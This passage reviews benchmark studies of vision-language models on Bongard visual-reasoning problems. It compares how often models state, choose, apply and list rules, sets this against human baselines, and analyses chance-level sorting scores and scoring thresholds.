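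Claude's rejection of correct rules is stranger than its failure to state rules, given how well it sorted the images. It placed both photographs correctly in 96 of these problems and rejected the correct rule for 63, so by the same kind of arithmetic it did both in at least 59. On Bongard-HOI, where it sorted 99 problems and accepted 32 correct rules, the minimum is 67. Difficulty wording the rule can't explain these cases, since the test supplied the wording. Perhaps Claude applied a strict standard and rejected a rule whenever a single photograph looked doubtful. The prompt told the models not to explain their verdicts, so the answers don't show why Claude rejected the rules.

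On the same problems, GPT-4o accepted 80 true rules but stated 40 with the Direct prompt and 52 with its best prompt. For this model at least, recognising a rule was easier than stating it.

Choosing the rule from a list was even easier, at least with photographs of everyday things. Małkiński and colleagues ran this test only on open models. InternVL2-8B picked the right Bongard-OpenWorld rule out of sixteen in 81% of cases, but it stated only 11 of the same hundred rules with the Direct prompt and sorted the images correctly for only 19 of the problems. Its larger successor, InternVL2.5 78B, picked the right rule every time. The wrong options came from other problems, so a model could exclude most of them by recognising the objects.

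That 19 is lower than independent coin tosses would produce. On Bongard-HOI the same model sorted 13, although 90% of the time it chose the right rule from sixteen. A model that matches rules to photographs that often should not do worse than chance at placing two more. Its low sorting scores probably come from the two-image task itself, either from malformed answers or from putting both images on one side.

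### Abstract rules in photographs

The models stated more rules for photographs than for drawings, perhaps because they had seen too few black-and-white diagrams in training, or perhaps because Bongard's rules are harder than those in the photograph problems, such as "a man without beard". The team built Bongard-RWR, which shows Bongard's rules in photographs, to tell these explanations apart.

GPT-4o first translated each rule into ten everyday versions, for example by turning triangles and squares into pyramids and rectangular buildings. A program fetched up to fifteen stock photographs for each side of each version, and GPT-4o discarded those that did not fit. The program stopped once three versions had two usable photographs per side, which gave each side six images with some variety.

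The initial set had 50 problems derived from Bongard's hundred, but many of the 50 were poor. The team dropped 14, replaced images in 24 and kept 12 unchanged. They then added 24 problems of their own, including 7 made by building and photographing small scenes, for a total of 60.

| Model | Stated, Direct | Stated, Descriptive | Sorted | True rules accepted | False rules rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
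| GPT-4o | 5 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 7 | 19 | 26 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 13 | 24 | 10 | 60 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0 | 0 | 16 | 13 | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 21 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 47 |
| Pixtral 12B | 1 | 1 | 26 | 58 | 9 |

All numbers are out of 60. The best result for stating the rule is Claude's 13 (22%) with the Descriptive prompt, about the same as the best result on the drawings.

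The models also struggled with photographs, and Małkiński and colleagues conclude that the drawings themselves were not the problem. That seems right but incomplete, because photographs brought a difficulty of their own. The models collectively solved 22 problems as drawings that none of them solved as photographs, and only 4 as photographs that none solved as drawings. Three of those 4 differ slightly from the original drawings.

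Claude failed on BP#3, for example, where the classic rule is "outline figures | solid figures". It answered that the left-hand photographs focus on practical, everyday objects and the right-hand ones on aesthetic or decorative elements. Both sides contain a red coffee cup on a saucer, but the saucers differ in the colour of the rim, which makes each one an outline or a solid disc. Claude described the kind of thing in the pictures, which is what most rules in Bongard-OpenWorld call for.

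### What people stated

Thirty people, mostly master's students, wrote down rules for the same 60 problems. They solved 39.2 (65%) on average, with individual scores ranging from 23 to 59. Every problem was solved by at least one person, but on ten of them more than two-thirds of the group failed. Participants rated the set's difficulty 7.6 out of 10.

The weakest participant, a student, solved 23 problems. Małkiński and colleagues write that this exceeds the combined total of the eight models, which had seven attempts each. They give that total as 22 there but as 23 elsewhere in the paper, which would make it a tie.

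The conditions favoured people in one respect. Their instructions warned that comparing the general content of the images might not be enough, and that some problems needed attention to detail. The models' introduction lacked this warning, which might have prevented mistakes like Claude's answer about practical and decorative objects. Nobody tested whether adding it would help, though it seems unlikely to raise a model's score from 22% to 65%.

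The team did not ask the participants to sort images, so there is no human figure to set beside the models' sorting scores.

### Sorting below chance

No model correctly sorted even half of the Bongard-RWR problems. Bad luck does not plausibly explain the weakest scores. GPT-4o got 15 out of 60 right, and a model that put one image on each side at random would score that low less than once in ten thousand tries.

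The most likely explanation is that the models sometimes put both images on the same side. According to the prompt, the images belong to different sides, but each has its own LEFT or RIGHT field, so a model that classifies them one at a time can easily answer LEFT for both. Putting both on the same side always counts as wrong. A model that guesses each image's side independently would get a quarter of the problems right on average, or 15 of 60. GPT-4o, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini scored between 15 and 19, within the range expected from such guessing.

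A model might also swap the two images if each looks more like the opposite group, as the similarity baseline did on Bongard-OpenWorld. Counting the wrong answers that put both images on the same side would show how often each error occurred, but the published scores give only the number of problems with both images right.

A follow-up test on altered photographs somewhat supports the same-side explanation. When the team cropped the photographs to squares, which removed empty space between them, InternVL2-8B rose from 16 to 29 and the larger InternVL2.5 38B from 13 to 25. Małkiński and colleagues attribute the gains to the relevant content being easier to see. But a model that guessed, always placing one image on each side, would average 30. InternVL2-8B could therefore have gained its 13 problems just by no longer giving the same answer twice, without recognising any rule. The highest score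 on any version of the set, Pixtral's 35 on the cropped photographs, could also have come from guessing.

Same-side answers can't account for every score. LLaVA-1.6 scored zero mainly because its output was malformed. Claude's 24 and Pixtral's 26 are too high for independent guessing, but either could have come from guessing that always puts one image on each side. Such guessing gives 26 or fewer about 18% of the time, and 24 or fewer about 8%. The two models may have guessed this way, or they may have recognised a few rules and placed the remaining images independently. Pawlonka and colleagues, the same three researchers, later added a test with a single image, which avoids this ambiguity.

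At either chance level, none of the proprietary models sorts more problems than it states. At 50%, their corrected sorting scores are all negative. At 25%, the level most favourable to them, Claude scores 20%, Gemini 9%, GPT-4 Turbo 4% and GPT-4o 0%. Each score is below the share of rules the same model stated with the Descriptive prompt, by 13 points for GPT-4o and by 2 to 4 points for the other three. Only Pixtral would still sort noticeably more than it states, 24% against 2%, and only if 25% is the right chance level for it. On these problems, which combine abstract rules with photographs, the four proprietary models showed no sign of sorting by anything they couldn't state, though they had sorted up to 99% of Bongard-HOI.

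## The Darmstadt study: stating a rule, applying a given rule and listing hypotheses

Wüst and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, give models the rule when they ask them to sort images. They describe what each side of a problem shows, present a single drawing and ask which description fits. The test therefore measures how well a model applies a given rule. The Warsaw team withheld the rule in its sorting test, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

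The study can show whether a model that states a rule can also use it. The strongest model tested was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and it usually could not use the rules it stated, at least under very strict scoring. It stated the rule for 44 of Bongard's hundred problems, but when the prompt supplied the rule, it placed all twelve drawings correctly in only 16 of those 44. The pattern was the opposite on everyday photographs, where models sorted the images correctly in far more problems than they could state the rule for.

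### Four tasks on the original hundred

Wüst and colleagues presented the study in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tested eight models on high-resolution versions of Bongard's drawings. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also appear in the Warsaw study. The others are o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three open models with 72 to 78 billion parameters (Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2.5).

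In the rule-stating task, each model got one picture with all twelve drawings. The team ran this three times per problem and had GPT-4o judge the answers. In the rule-choosing task, the model got the same picture with a list of 100 or 10 rule pairs, again three times.

To test whether a model could apply a given rule, the team showed it each of a problem's twelve drawings separately and asked a question about the drawing. The team supplied two of these questions as examples, and a language model wrote the rest from the answer key. One example, for BP#16, asks whether a spiral turns clockwise or counterclockwise, starting from the centre. Each model answered three times per drawing, except o1, which answered once. A problem counts as solved if the model gets all twelve drawings right, each in at least two of its three runs.

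In the last task, the model had to propose twenty different rule pairs for a problem. It was free to include wrong ones and was told not to say which pair seemed most likely. It succeeded if the designer's rule was among the twenty. Each model did this once per problem.

| Model | Stated | Chosen from 100 | Chosen from 10 | Applied to all twelve drawings | Listed among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
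| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 24 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 | 24 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 | 30 | 46 |
| InternVL2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 | 16 | 49 |
| Qwen2-VL | 14 | 11 | 66 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 | 22 | 42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 32 |

All scores are out of 100 problems. The scores for stating and choosing are averages over three runs, which is why o1 has 43 here. When Wüst and colleagues compare tasks, they count a problem's rule as stated if at least two of the three runs succeed, which gives o1 a score of 44.

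Claude stated 31 rules in the Darmstadt study, against 13 with the Warsaw team's Direct prompt on the same drawings. GPT-4o stated 25, against 17 in the Warsaw study, and Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 8, against 7. Only the Darmstadt prompt makes the model describe each drawing first. The two teams also used different judges and may have used different versions of the models. Any of these could account for the differences.

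The scores are uncertain partly because the judge disagreed with human experts on about 9% of verdicts. If all the disagreements were in the same direction, o1's score of 43 would be off by about nine problems. An error that large would make the order of Claude and GPT-4o uncertain, but o1 would still be well ahead of the weaker models.

Giving the models a list of all hundred rules helped less than one would expect. o1 gained 14 problems and Claude gained 6, while GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision did slightly worse than when they had to state the rule themselves. Cutting the list to ten rules helped every model a great deal, and GPT-4o went from 23 problems to 68. The right rule was on both lists, so the 45 extra problems came from removing wrong rules. Guessing accounts for little of this gain, since correcting for it lowers 68% only to 64%. Wüst and colleagues leave open whether the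 models understood more or just had fewer rules to eliminate.

The listing scores are the hardest to interpret. LLaVA-OneVision's score rose from 7 when stating one rule to 32 when listing hypotheses, and o1's rose from 44 to 72. Some of that increase is real, because a model may generate the right rule but give another as its answer. But each list also gives the judge up to twenty chances to accept a wrong rule. If the judge assesses each hypothesis separately and accepts 1% of the wrong ones, it would pass 18% of lists of twenty wrong hypotheses (1 − 0.99²⁰). Correcting for this would lower o1's score from 72 to about 66 and LLaVA-OneVision's from 32 to about 17. The 1% is an assumption, but hardly a pessimistic one for a judge that disagrees with experts on 9% of answers.

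### BP#8: a rule that every model could apply and none could state

In BP#8, the shape is on the right side of the frame in every left-hand drawing and on the left side in every right-hand drawing. The eight models made 24 attempts to state this rule and failed every time. Some answers mentioned distorted shapes, horizontal symmetry or curved lines. The rule was also missing from all eight lists of twenty hypotheses, even though the prompt for that task gave an example rule about shapes in the upper and lower halves of the drawings.

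When the question included the rule, the models gave 262 correct answers out of 264. Seven of them placed every drawing correctly in every run, and Claude got 94% right.

The models had trouble with position rules even when they didn't have to come up with the rule themselves. Given ten rule pairs that included the right one, they picked it in 2 of 24 attempts, about what guessing would give, and with a hundred pairs they never picked it. This suggests that the problem isn't only that the models can see where a shape is but don't come up with position as a possible rule.

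The models failed the three tests that used the picture of the whole problem (stating, listing and choosing) and passed the one that used single drawings. They may have confused "left" and "right" in the whole picture, because the drawings in the left-hand group have their shapes on the right. A single drawing has only one left and one right, so this confusion would explain the scores, but this is a guess.

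To test whether the combined picture was causing failures in general, Wüst and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude the drawings as separate images and asked for the rules again. GPT-4o solved 24 problems either way, and Claude solved 31 with the combined picture and 32 with separate images. The combined picture therefore can't explain most of the failures, though it may still explain this one.

In BP#37, a milder case, the rule is whether a triangle or a circle is on top. No model stated it in any run, but o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro classified every drawing correctly, and the other five models each got at least 89% right. Four of the eight models did include the rule among their twenty hypotheses. People also found the rule hard to identify, and only 4 of the 20 participants in the team's human study stated it.

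### BP#18: a rule that o1 could state and not apply

In BP#18, the left-hand figures narrow to a neck and the right-hand ones do not. In all three runs, o1 stated this rule and picked it from a hundred rules and from ten. It also included the rule among its hypotheses. But when given the rule and one drawing at a time, it classified six of the twelve drawings correctly (50%). Claude stated the rule in two of three runs and classified 39% of the drawings correctly.

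A model can score 50% by guessing, or by giving the same answer to every drawing. The team published answers for individual drawings in four other problems. In one of these, BP#16, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL called all twelve spirals clockwise in all three runs. o1 also scored 50% on the spirals, but its answers were mixed, which looks more like guessing. It isn't known whether o1 guessed or repeated one answer on BP#18.

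o1 may have stated the rule from memory. Another possibility is that the neck is easier to see when the whole problem is there. Langenfeld and colleagues use BP#19, where the neck is horizontal on one side and vertical on the other, as an example of a concept that a solver is unlikely to have met before. Six figures with a neck next to six without show how much narrowing counts. The word "neck" and a single drawing leave that open, especially if the question was badly worded.

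Missing examples do not seem to be the main trouble in general, because GPT-4o scored about the same with and without them. When Langenfeld and colleagues gave it the rule and ten labelled drawings, it classified 77.5% of the remaining drawings correctly. In the Darmstadt appendix, where it had the rule but no examples, its scores average 76%. The two tests differ in other ways, and examples might still help on BP#18.

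Some mistakes look more systematic than a failure to see the concept. BP#55 shows a shape with a cavity and a small circle near it, and the task is to tell whether the circle is to the left or right of the cavity, as seen from inside the shape. GPT-4o, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL gave the same twelve answers in every run, and six of them were wrong. Wüst and colleagues found that the models' answers strongly correlated with whether the circle was on the left or right of the drawing as a whole. The models apparently relied on this property, which they had identified well in BP#8, even though it is the wrong one for BP#55.

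Models can also give correct answers with incorrect explanations. In BP#29, a model has to decide whether there are more small shapes inside or outside a larger one. Most of the answers were right, but Wüst and colleagues found that only Claude had counted the shapes correctly. The other models chose the right side but gave wrong numbers in their explanations. Perhaps they had roughly estimated where most of the shapes were, but the counts they gave can't have been an accurate description of how they reached their answers.

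### What twelve correct answers require

A model states a rule in one answer, but it has to classify all twelve drawings correctly to pass the applying test. If it classifies 95% of drawings correctly and its errors are independent, it would pass on only 54% of problems (0.95¹²).

The number of runs matters too. Every model but o1 had three tries at each drawing and needed only two correct, so one wrong answer did not change the result for that drawing. A model with 95% accuracy has a 99.3% chance of being right at least twice in three tries, and therefore a 92% chance of getting all twelve drawings right.

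| Accuracy per drawing | All twelve right, one run | All twelve right, two of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 54% | 92% |
| 90% | 28% | 71% |
| 80% | 7% | 27% |

The last column assumes that errors are also independent from one run to the next. BP#55 shows that they often aren't, and a model that repeats the same mistake gains nothing from a second try. But the extra runs did raise scores. When Wüst and colleagues required a correct answer in all three runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 30 problems to 19, GPT-4o from 24 to 19 and Claude from 22 to 16. With one run, each would probably have scored in between.

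This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Wüst and colleagues find it surprising that the models that state the most rules are relatively poor at applying them, but o1 may have done poorly partly because it had only one try. The 24 problems it solved in one run could reflect about the same skill as the 30 that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved with two correct answers out of three.

The appendix gives each model's accuracy on every problem, which shows how close o1 came. The totals below are sums of o1's scores.

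| Drawings classified correctly | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 24 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 2 |

If one mistake were allowed, o1 would have passed 39 problems instead of 24, and with two allowed, 50. Both thresholds would still be hard to reach by luck, since guessing gets at least ten of twelve right only 2% of the time.

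o1 classified 77% of all drawings correctly. If it had been equally accurate on every problem, with independent errors, it would have got all twelve right in only about 5 problems. It did so in 24, because its errors were concentrated in some problems and absent from others. Sixteen problems were at exactly 50%. Evidently there are rules that o1 can apply reliably and others that it can't apply at all, as well as many in between.

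o1 stated the rule for 44 problems but also classified every drawing correctly in only 16 of them, which leaves 28 where it appears to state a rule it can't apply. The threshold of classifying every drawing correctly could account for much of this gap. If o1 could apply all 44 rules with 95% accuracy on each drawing, it would still fail about 20 of the problems through occasional slips.

The strict threshold cannot fully explain the failures, because many of them are too large. At 95% accuracy, a model should misclassify three or more drawings in only 2% of problems, or about one of the 44, but o1 did so in at least 14. In at least 12 others it misclassified only one or two, so the threshold could explain a little under half of the 28 cases. The rest, including BP#18, need another explanation.

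### Four types of behaviour

Wüst and colleagues compare the tasks problem by problem and name four combinations of success and failure. The last column gives examples of problems on which o1 showed each combination.

| Type | States the rule | Applies it to all twelve | Lists it | Problems for o1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | BP#24, a circle or no circle |
| II | No | Yes | Yes | 6 | BP#37, a triangle or a circle on top |
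| III | Yes | No | Yes | 26 | BP#18, a neck or no neck |
| IV | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 | BP#71, figures nested three deep |

Of the 44 problems o1 solved, 14 (32%) fell under Type IV. One would expect all 44 to do so if o1 solved problems by finding a rule and checking it against each drawing. For two of the others, o1 stated the rule but neither applied it to every drawing nor listed it among its hypotheses.

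Models that could state a problem's rule were more likely to apply it correctly, though this may only mean that some problems are easier in every way. o1 passed the applying test on 24 problems. If the two abilities were unrelated, it would have succeeded at both on about 11 problems (44% of 24), but it did so on 16. The expected and actual numbers were about 6 and 11 for GPT-4o, and about 7 and 11 for Claude. The small overlap between stating and applying surprised Wüst and colleagues, but o1's overlap could not have been more than 24.

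Which failure was more common depended on the model. This table is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Stated and applied | Stated, not applied | Applied, not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| InternVL2.5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-OneVision are missing because their counts are inconsistent. Each is reported to have both stated the rule and listed it among its hypotheses on more problems than it stated the rule on in total.

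Only o1 and Claude more often stated a rule without applying it than the reverse. The paper's most striking result is therefore about the two best solvers, and o1's share of it is inflated because o1 was run only once. The weaker models more often applied a rule they hadn't been able to state, which is less puzzling because the applying test gives them the rule.

Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models may infer a likely rule from the whole set of drawings without checking it against each one. That fits BP#18, but so do other explanations. The result also doesn't show that a model's stated rule is an unfaithful explanation, because the model never has to sort by a rule it has stated itself. The applying test uses the designer's rule in someone else's wording.

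Wüst and colleagues suggest a process with several stages, in which a model might first propose rules and then test them. This might help with the problems whose rule a model could apply and list but not state. But if the test were as strict as the study's and accepted a rule only when all twelve drawings fitted, o1 would find the designer's rule in at most 20 problems, fewer than half of the 44 it solved by answering directly. Those 20 problems (6 of Type II and 14 of Type IV) are the only ones in which it both listed the right rule and classified all twelve drawings by it. Keeping the rule that fitted the most drawings would probably work better. The Darmstadt group later used programs for part of the checking, in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*.

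### How people did

Wüst and colleagues recruited 30 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The participants worked through BP#2 to BP#100 in Bongard's order, over three sessions of about half an hour each. BP#1 served as the example in the instructions. For each problem, they had to write a rule for each side or click "I don't know". They were paid and received a bonus for correct answers. Twenty-three people finished. The team excluded two who had attempted half the problems or fewer and one who had written nonsense in the last session, which left 20.

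On average, these 20 people solved 47% of the problems. The five best averaged 63%, and the top scorer solved 68 problems. o1 solved 43%, close to the human average, but it succeeded on different kinds of rules.

| Kind of rule | People, average | Five best people | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 54% | 69% | 77% |
| Spatial relation | 46% | 60% | 17% |
| Number | 36% | 57% | 42% |
| Size | 53% | 57% | 67% |
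| Sameness | 47% | 74% | 29% |

The concept group includes rules such as convex against concave. Wüst and colleagues point out that a model may know such geometrical terms better than the average participant. Only 7 of the 20 people stated the rule of BP#18, which is also in this group. Spatial relations are the largest group, with 41 problems, and o1 solved about 7 of them. The size and sameness groups have only 6 and 7 problems, so their percentages mean little.

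Spatial rules were also the hardest to apply for the models that Langenfeld and colleagues tested. Even with labelled examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified only 74% of drawings correctly when the rule was about space, compared with 97% when it was about size. At least for these problems, trouble seeing the relation would explain failures at both tasks.

The human average looks low for puzzles that people are supposed to find easy, and an earlier study found much higher scores. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2024) tested people in a laboratory for *Solving Bongard Problems With a Visual Language and Pragmatic Constraints*, the journal version of their 2018 paper. The five participants who worked on all the problems solved 42 of 49 on average, and the lowest score was 40. On the same 49 problems, the online participants averaged 20, with scores from 7 to 31.

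Wüst and colleagues give two likely reasons. The laboratory participants were university students, while Prolific participants vary widely in education and experience. The two studies also had different rules for skipping. Online participants were paid partly by the session, so they had little reason to spend ten minutes on one puzzle. They could skip a problem at any time, and those who did so skipped after 49 seconds on average. In the laboratory, Depeweg and colleagues allowed skipping only after two minutes.

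Whether o1 outperformed people depends on the comparison group. It solved about 25 of those 49 problems, more than the average online participant but far fewer than anyone in the laboratory. The online figure is best read as a measure of how people perform when they can give up quickly, rather than of what they can do.

People were not asked to apply the rules, so we can't tell how often someone who states a rule would then misclassify a drawing. Twelve correct answers in a row would be a demanding standard for people too, especially on a rule like BP#18's, where a slight narrowing might or might not count as a neck.

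Later models have passed the average for online participants at stating rules. Langenfeld and colleagues counted 44 correct rules from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just below that average, but Wüst and colleagues report on their project page that o3 solved 53 problems and GPT-5 solved 64, about the level of the five best online participants. They also report that both models still failed BP#8 and had trouble recognising concepts reliably when given the rule.

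## Bongard-RWR+ (2025): abstract rules in photograph-like images

The Warsaw team's results on abstract rules in photographs were hard to interpret, partly because Bongard-RWR has only 60 problems. A model that guesses, with a 50% chance of being right on each problem, will usually get between 22 and 38 right, so a modest ability to sort could easily go unnoticed. In August 2025 the same team (Pawlonka and colleagues) released Bongard-RWR+, which has 5,400 problems. Its photograph-like images come from an image generator.

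### Making 5,400 problems from 54

The team started from the photographs in Bongard-RWR. Pixtral 12B received each photograph and the rule for its side, then wrote two short prompts, one describing the picture in terms of the rule and one describing the opposite. If the rule was vertical lines and the photograph showed striped socks, the prompts might be "socks with vertical lines" and "socks with horizontal lines". A language model then wrote fifteen variations on the first prompt, keeping the rule and changing the rest. For instance, an empty white bowl could become an empty red plate on a wooden table. Flux.1-dev, an image generator, drew each variation, using the second prompt to specify what to avoid.

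The generator often got the rule wrong. For "four parts | five parts", one of its pictures had six petals. Two annotators therefore labelled every image as fitting the left-hand rule, the right-hand rule or neither. They agreed on 77.3% of the images and put 5% on opposite sides. After discussing the disagreements, they had discarded 30.2% of all images. The models chose the right rule less often, by 4 to 9 points on average, when the team built small problems in which half the images were rejects.

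Rejections were most common for rules about rotation (39%) and least common for rules about branching and similarity (14% each). The team dropped six of the 60 source problems because too few images passed. The new set lacks the rule that separates clockwise from counterclockwise spirals, for example. The remaining rules therefore lean towards those an image generator can draw, which may also be easier for a vision-language model to see.

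For each of the 54 remaining source problems, a program assembled ten left-hand and ten right-hand sets, each with six example images and one test image. It chose the images in each set to look as different from one another as possible. Pairing every left-hand set with every right-hand set gave 100 problems for each source problem.

The new problems are therefore far from independent. They cover only 49 distinct rules and use at most 1,080 different test images, each appearing in ten problems. If a model gives the same answer to a test image every time, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 6.5 points for 60 problems. A difference of one or two points between models can still be noise.

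Pawlonka and colleagues also checked whether generated images are a fair substitute for real ones. They had four models choose rules from lists for small problems with generated or real images, and found correlations above 0.99 between the two sets of scores. Each correlation rests on only four data points, one for each list length, and scores fall on any dataset as the list gets longer, so the correlations were almost certain to be high. The per-rule comparison is more informative. With three images per side, performance differed by 10 points or less on 40 of the 54 rules. It differed by more than 20 points on seven rules, and the models did better with generated images on all seven.

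### Six tasks and their scores

Pawlonka and colleagues define six tasks. In two of them, the model sorts test images, one in the first task and a pair in the second. Two more are the same, except that the model is given only model-written descriptions of every image. In the last two, the model chooses the rule from a list of 2, 4, 8 or 16 in one and states it in free text in the other.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for every task except stating the rule, which is not scored that way. InternVL2.5 wrote the descriptions that the open models used.

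| Model | One image | Two images | One description | Two descriptions | Rule chosen from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50 | 25 to 50 | 50 | 25 to 50 | 6 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 50 | 39 | 57 | 49 | 57 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 49 | 44 | 58 | 42 | 38 |
| LLaVA-Next 110B | 50 | 50 | 54 | 43 | 19 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 8B | 48 | 45 | 51 | 41 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (text only) | – | – | 57 | 56 | – |
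| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | – | 70 | – | 82 |
| Similarity baseline | 52 | 54 | 49 | 50 | – |

All four open models sorted single images at chance. They scored lower on pairs, and Pawlonka and colleagues confirm that some models put both images on the same side, which supports the explanation suggested above for the Warsaw results. If InternVL2.5 was otherwise guessing, it would have to do this in about 22% of problems to score 39%.

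The similarity baseline compares image embeddings. It finds the example on each side that is least like the test image, then picks the side whose least similar example is closer to it. It uses the least similar example because a rule has to hold for every image on its side. Pawlonka and colleagues find it striking that this program beat every open model, but its two-point lead on single images is small enough to be due to chance.

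Training on the problems didn't help either. SNAIL, the learner that did best on Bongard-OpenWorld, scored 48% here after training on 51,840 problems made from the same pool of images.

Pawlonka and colleagues later ran three newer proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, on some of the tasks. They report that Gemini did best. It sorted "one figure | two figures" perfectly and "triangles | circles" 93% of the time. On all but its five best rules, it averaged about 62%, with every rule counted equally. The team reports no human scores for the new set, so we don't know how well people would do.

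### What descriptions add

Descriptions raised the open models' scores on single images by 3 to 9 points, but the gain varied widely across rules. InternVL2.5 sorted "one figure | two figures" correctly 98% of the time from descriptions, but at most 58% from the images. It could evidently count the figures in a single image but had trouble comparing thirteen images at once.

Some details get lost in the descriptions. For the rule about which side of a figure has thicker shading, the models averaged 55% when given images and 46% when given descriptions. That difference is small for a rule with at most 20 test images, but the captions for Bongard-OpenWorld also lost details.

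### Coarse and fine-grained rules

Pawlonka and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can recognise coarse-grained concepts, like those in Bongard-OpenWorld, but struggle with fine-grained ones. In the Warsaw study, for example, InternVL2.5 78B picked the right rule from sixteen options every time on Bongard-OpenWorld, but 57% of the time on Bongard-RWR+.

Accuracy also varied widely within the new set. With sixteen options, InternVL2.5 chose correctly about 75% of the time when the rule was about shape, size or branching, but less than half the time when it was about contour, rotation or angle. With four options, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 22% on "outline figures | solid figures" and 16% on whether long sides curve inwards or outwards. For one outline problem, it chose a rule about elongated and compact figures, and supported it by listing stones and a clock among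 the left-hand images, although both were on the right.

Colour was not the obstacle. The models chose rules about as well, and sometimes better, when the team converted the images to greyscale.

### More example images

To vary the number of examples, the team built an easier version of the dataset, in which the images on each side differ more from one another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the models that improved most.

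| Images per side | InternVL2.5, one image | Qwen2-VL, one image | InternVL2.5, one description | DeepSeek-R1, one description | InternVL2.5, rule chosen from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 51 | 56 | 56 | 46 |
| 3 | 54 | 54 | 60 | 62 | 54 |
| 4 | 54 | 54 | 61 | 64 | 46 |
| 5 | 54 | 55 | 62 | 64 | 58 |
| 6 | 55 | 57 | 67 | 70 | 62 |

Extra examples helped much more as text descriptions than as images. Going from two to six examples per side added 14 points to the score of DeepSeek-R1, which read descriptions, but only 4 to 6 points to the scores of the two models sorting from images. LLaVA-Next and MiniCPM-o barely improved with more images.

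Even those small gains from images may not come from finding the rules. With six images per side, the similarity baseline sorted 59% of single images correctly in this version, more than any of the open models. Qwen2-VL's 57% is therefore weak evidence that it found any rules, since a model could score that high from surface resemblance alone.

InternVL2.5 also did better when the images on each side differed more from one another. When the main set's problems were divided into three groups by this variety, the model chose the right rule from sixteen in 50% of the least varied problems and 62% of the most varied. If the images for "vertical" are all trees, for example, a solver may settle on "nature" instead.

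### Scoring the stated rules

Pawlonka and colleagues scored answers only by comparing the text of each rule a model stated with the designer's rule. Unlike the Warsaw study, they did not use models as judges. They used BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and BERTScore. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, so it gives some credit for synonyms.

| Model and input | Rule chosen from 16 | BLEU-1 | METEOR | CIDEr | BERTScore |
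|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, images | 57% | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| Qwen2-VL, images | 38% | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.007 | −0.025 |
| LLaVA-Next, images | 19% | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| MiniCPM-o, images | 19% | 0.077 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2-VL, descriptions | – | 0.132 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.117 |

These metrics don't track whether a model can recognise the rule. MiniCPM-o beat InternVL2.5 on three of the four, although InternVL2.5 chose the right rule three times as often. Perhaps MiniCPM-o's phrasing happened to be closer to the answer key.

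The scores are uniformly low. The team rescaled BERTScore so that unrelated sentences score about zero, and the answers from images scored barely higher. On Bongard-OpenWorld, GPT-4V had a CIDEr score of 0.527, more than thirty times InternVL2.5's score here, though the models and the style of the answer keys also differ. The team also read some of the answers and found that the models generally struggled to express the rules. Most of the answers were probably wrong, but nobody has counted how many were right.

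### Whether the gap survives

When the open models work from images on Bongard-RWR+, their sorting scores are about zero after correcting for guessing. They therefore can't show the gap between sorting and stating the rule that Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed on everyday photographs, since even a model that stated no rules would score about the same on both tasks. These models seem to fail at both tasks when the rule is abstract, as the proprietary models did on the original 60 problems.

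When models sort from descriptions of the images, they may still sort better than they state the rules. DeepSeek-R1's 70% accuracy on the easier version becomes 40% after correcting for guessing. If it stated far fewer than 40% of the rules correctly, there would again be a gap between sorting and stating, but we can't tell from the text metrics whether it did.

The newer proprietary models may also have a gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65% on single images, or 30% after correction, and the team did not test it separately on stating rules. As in the Warsaw study, the models had to write a concept before choosing a side, but the team reports scores only for the choice of side.

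Models were much better at choosing a rule than at sorting by one. After correction, Gemini scored 81% at choosing the right rule from a list of sixteen, and InternVL2.5 scored 54%. When sorting single images, they scored 30% and zero. Pawlonka and colleagues attribute the gap to models ruling out wrong options. The list also supplies ideas that a model might not come up with, such as comparing contours, so recognising the right rule in a list is poor evidence that a model could have used it to sort a new image.

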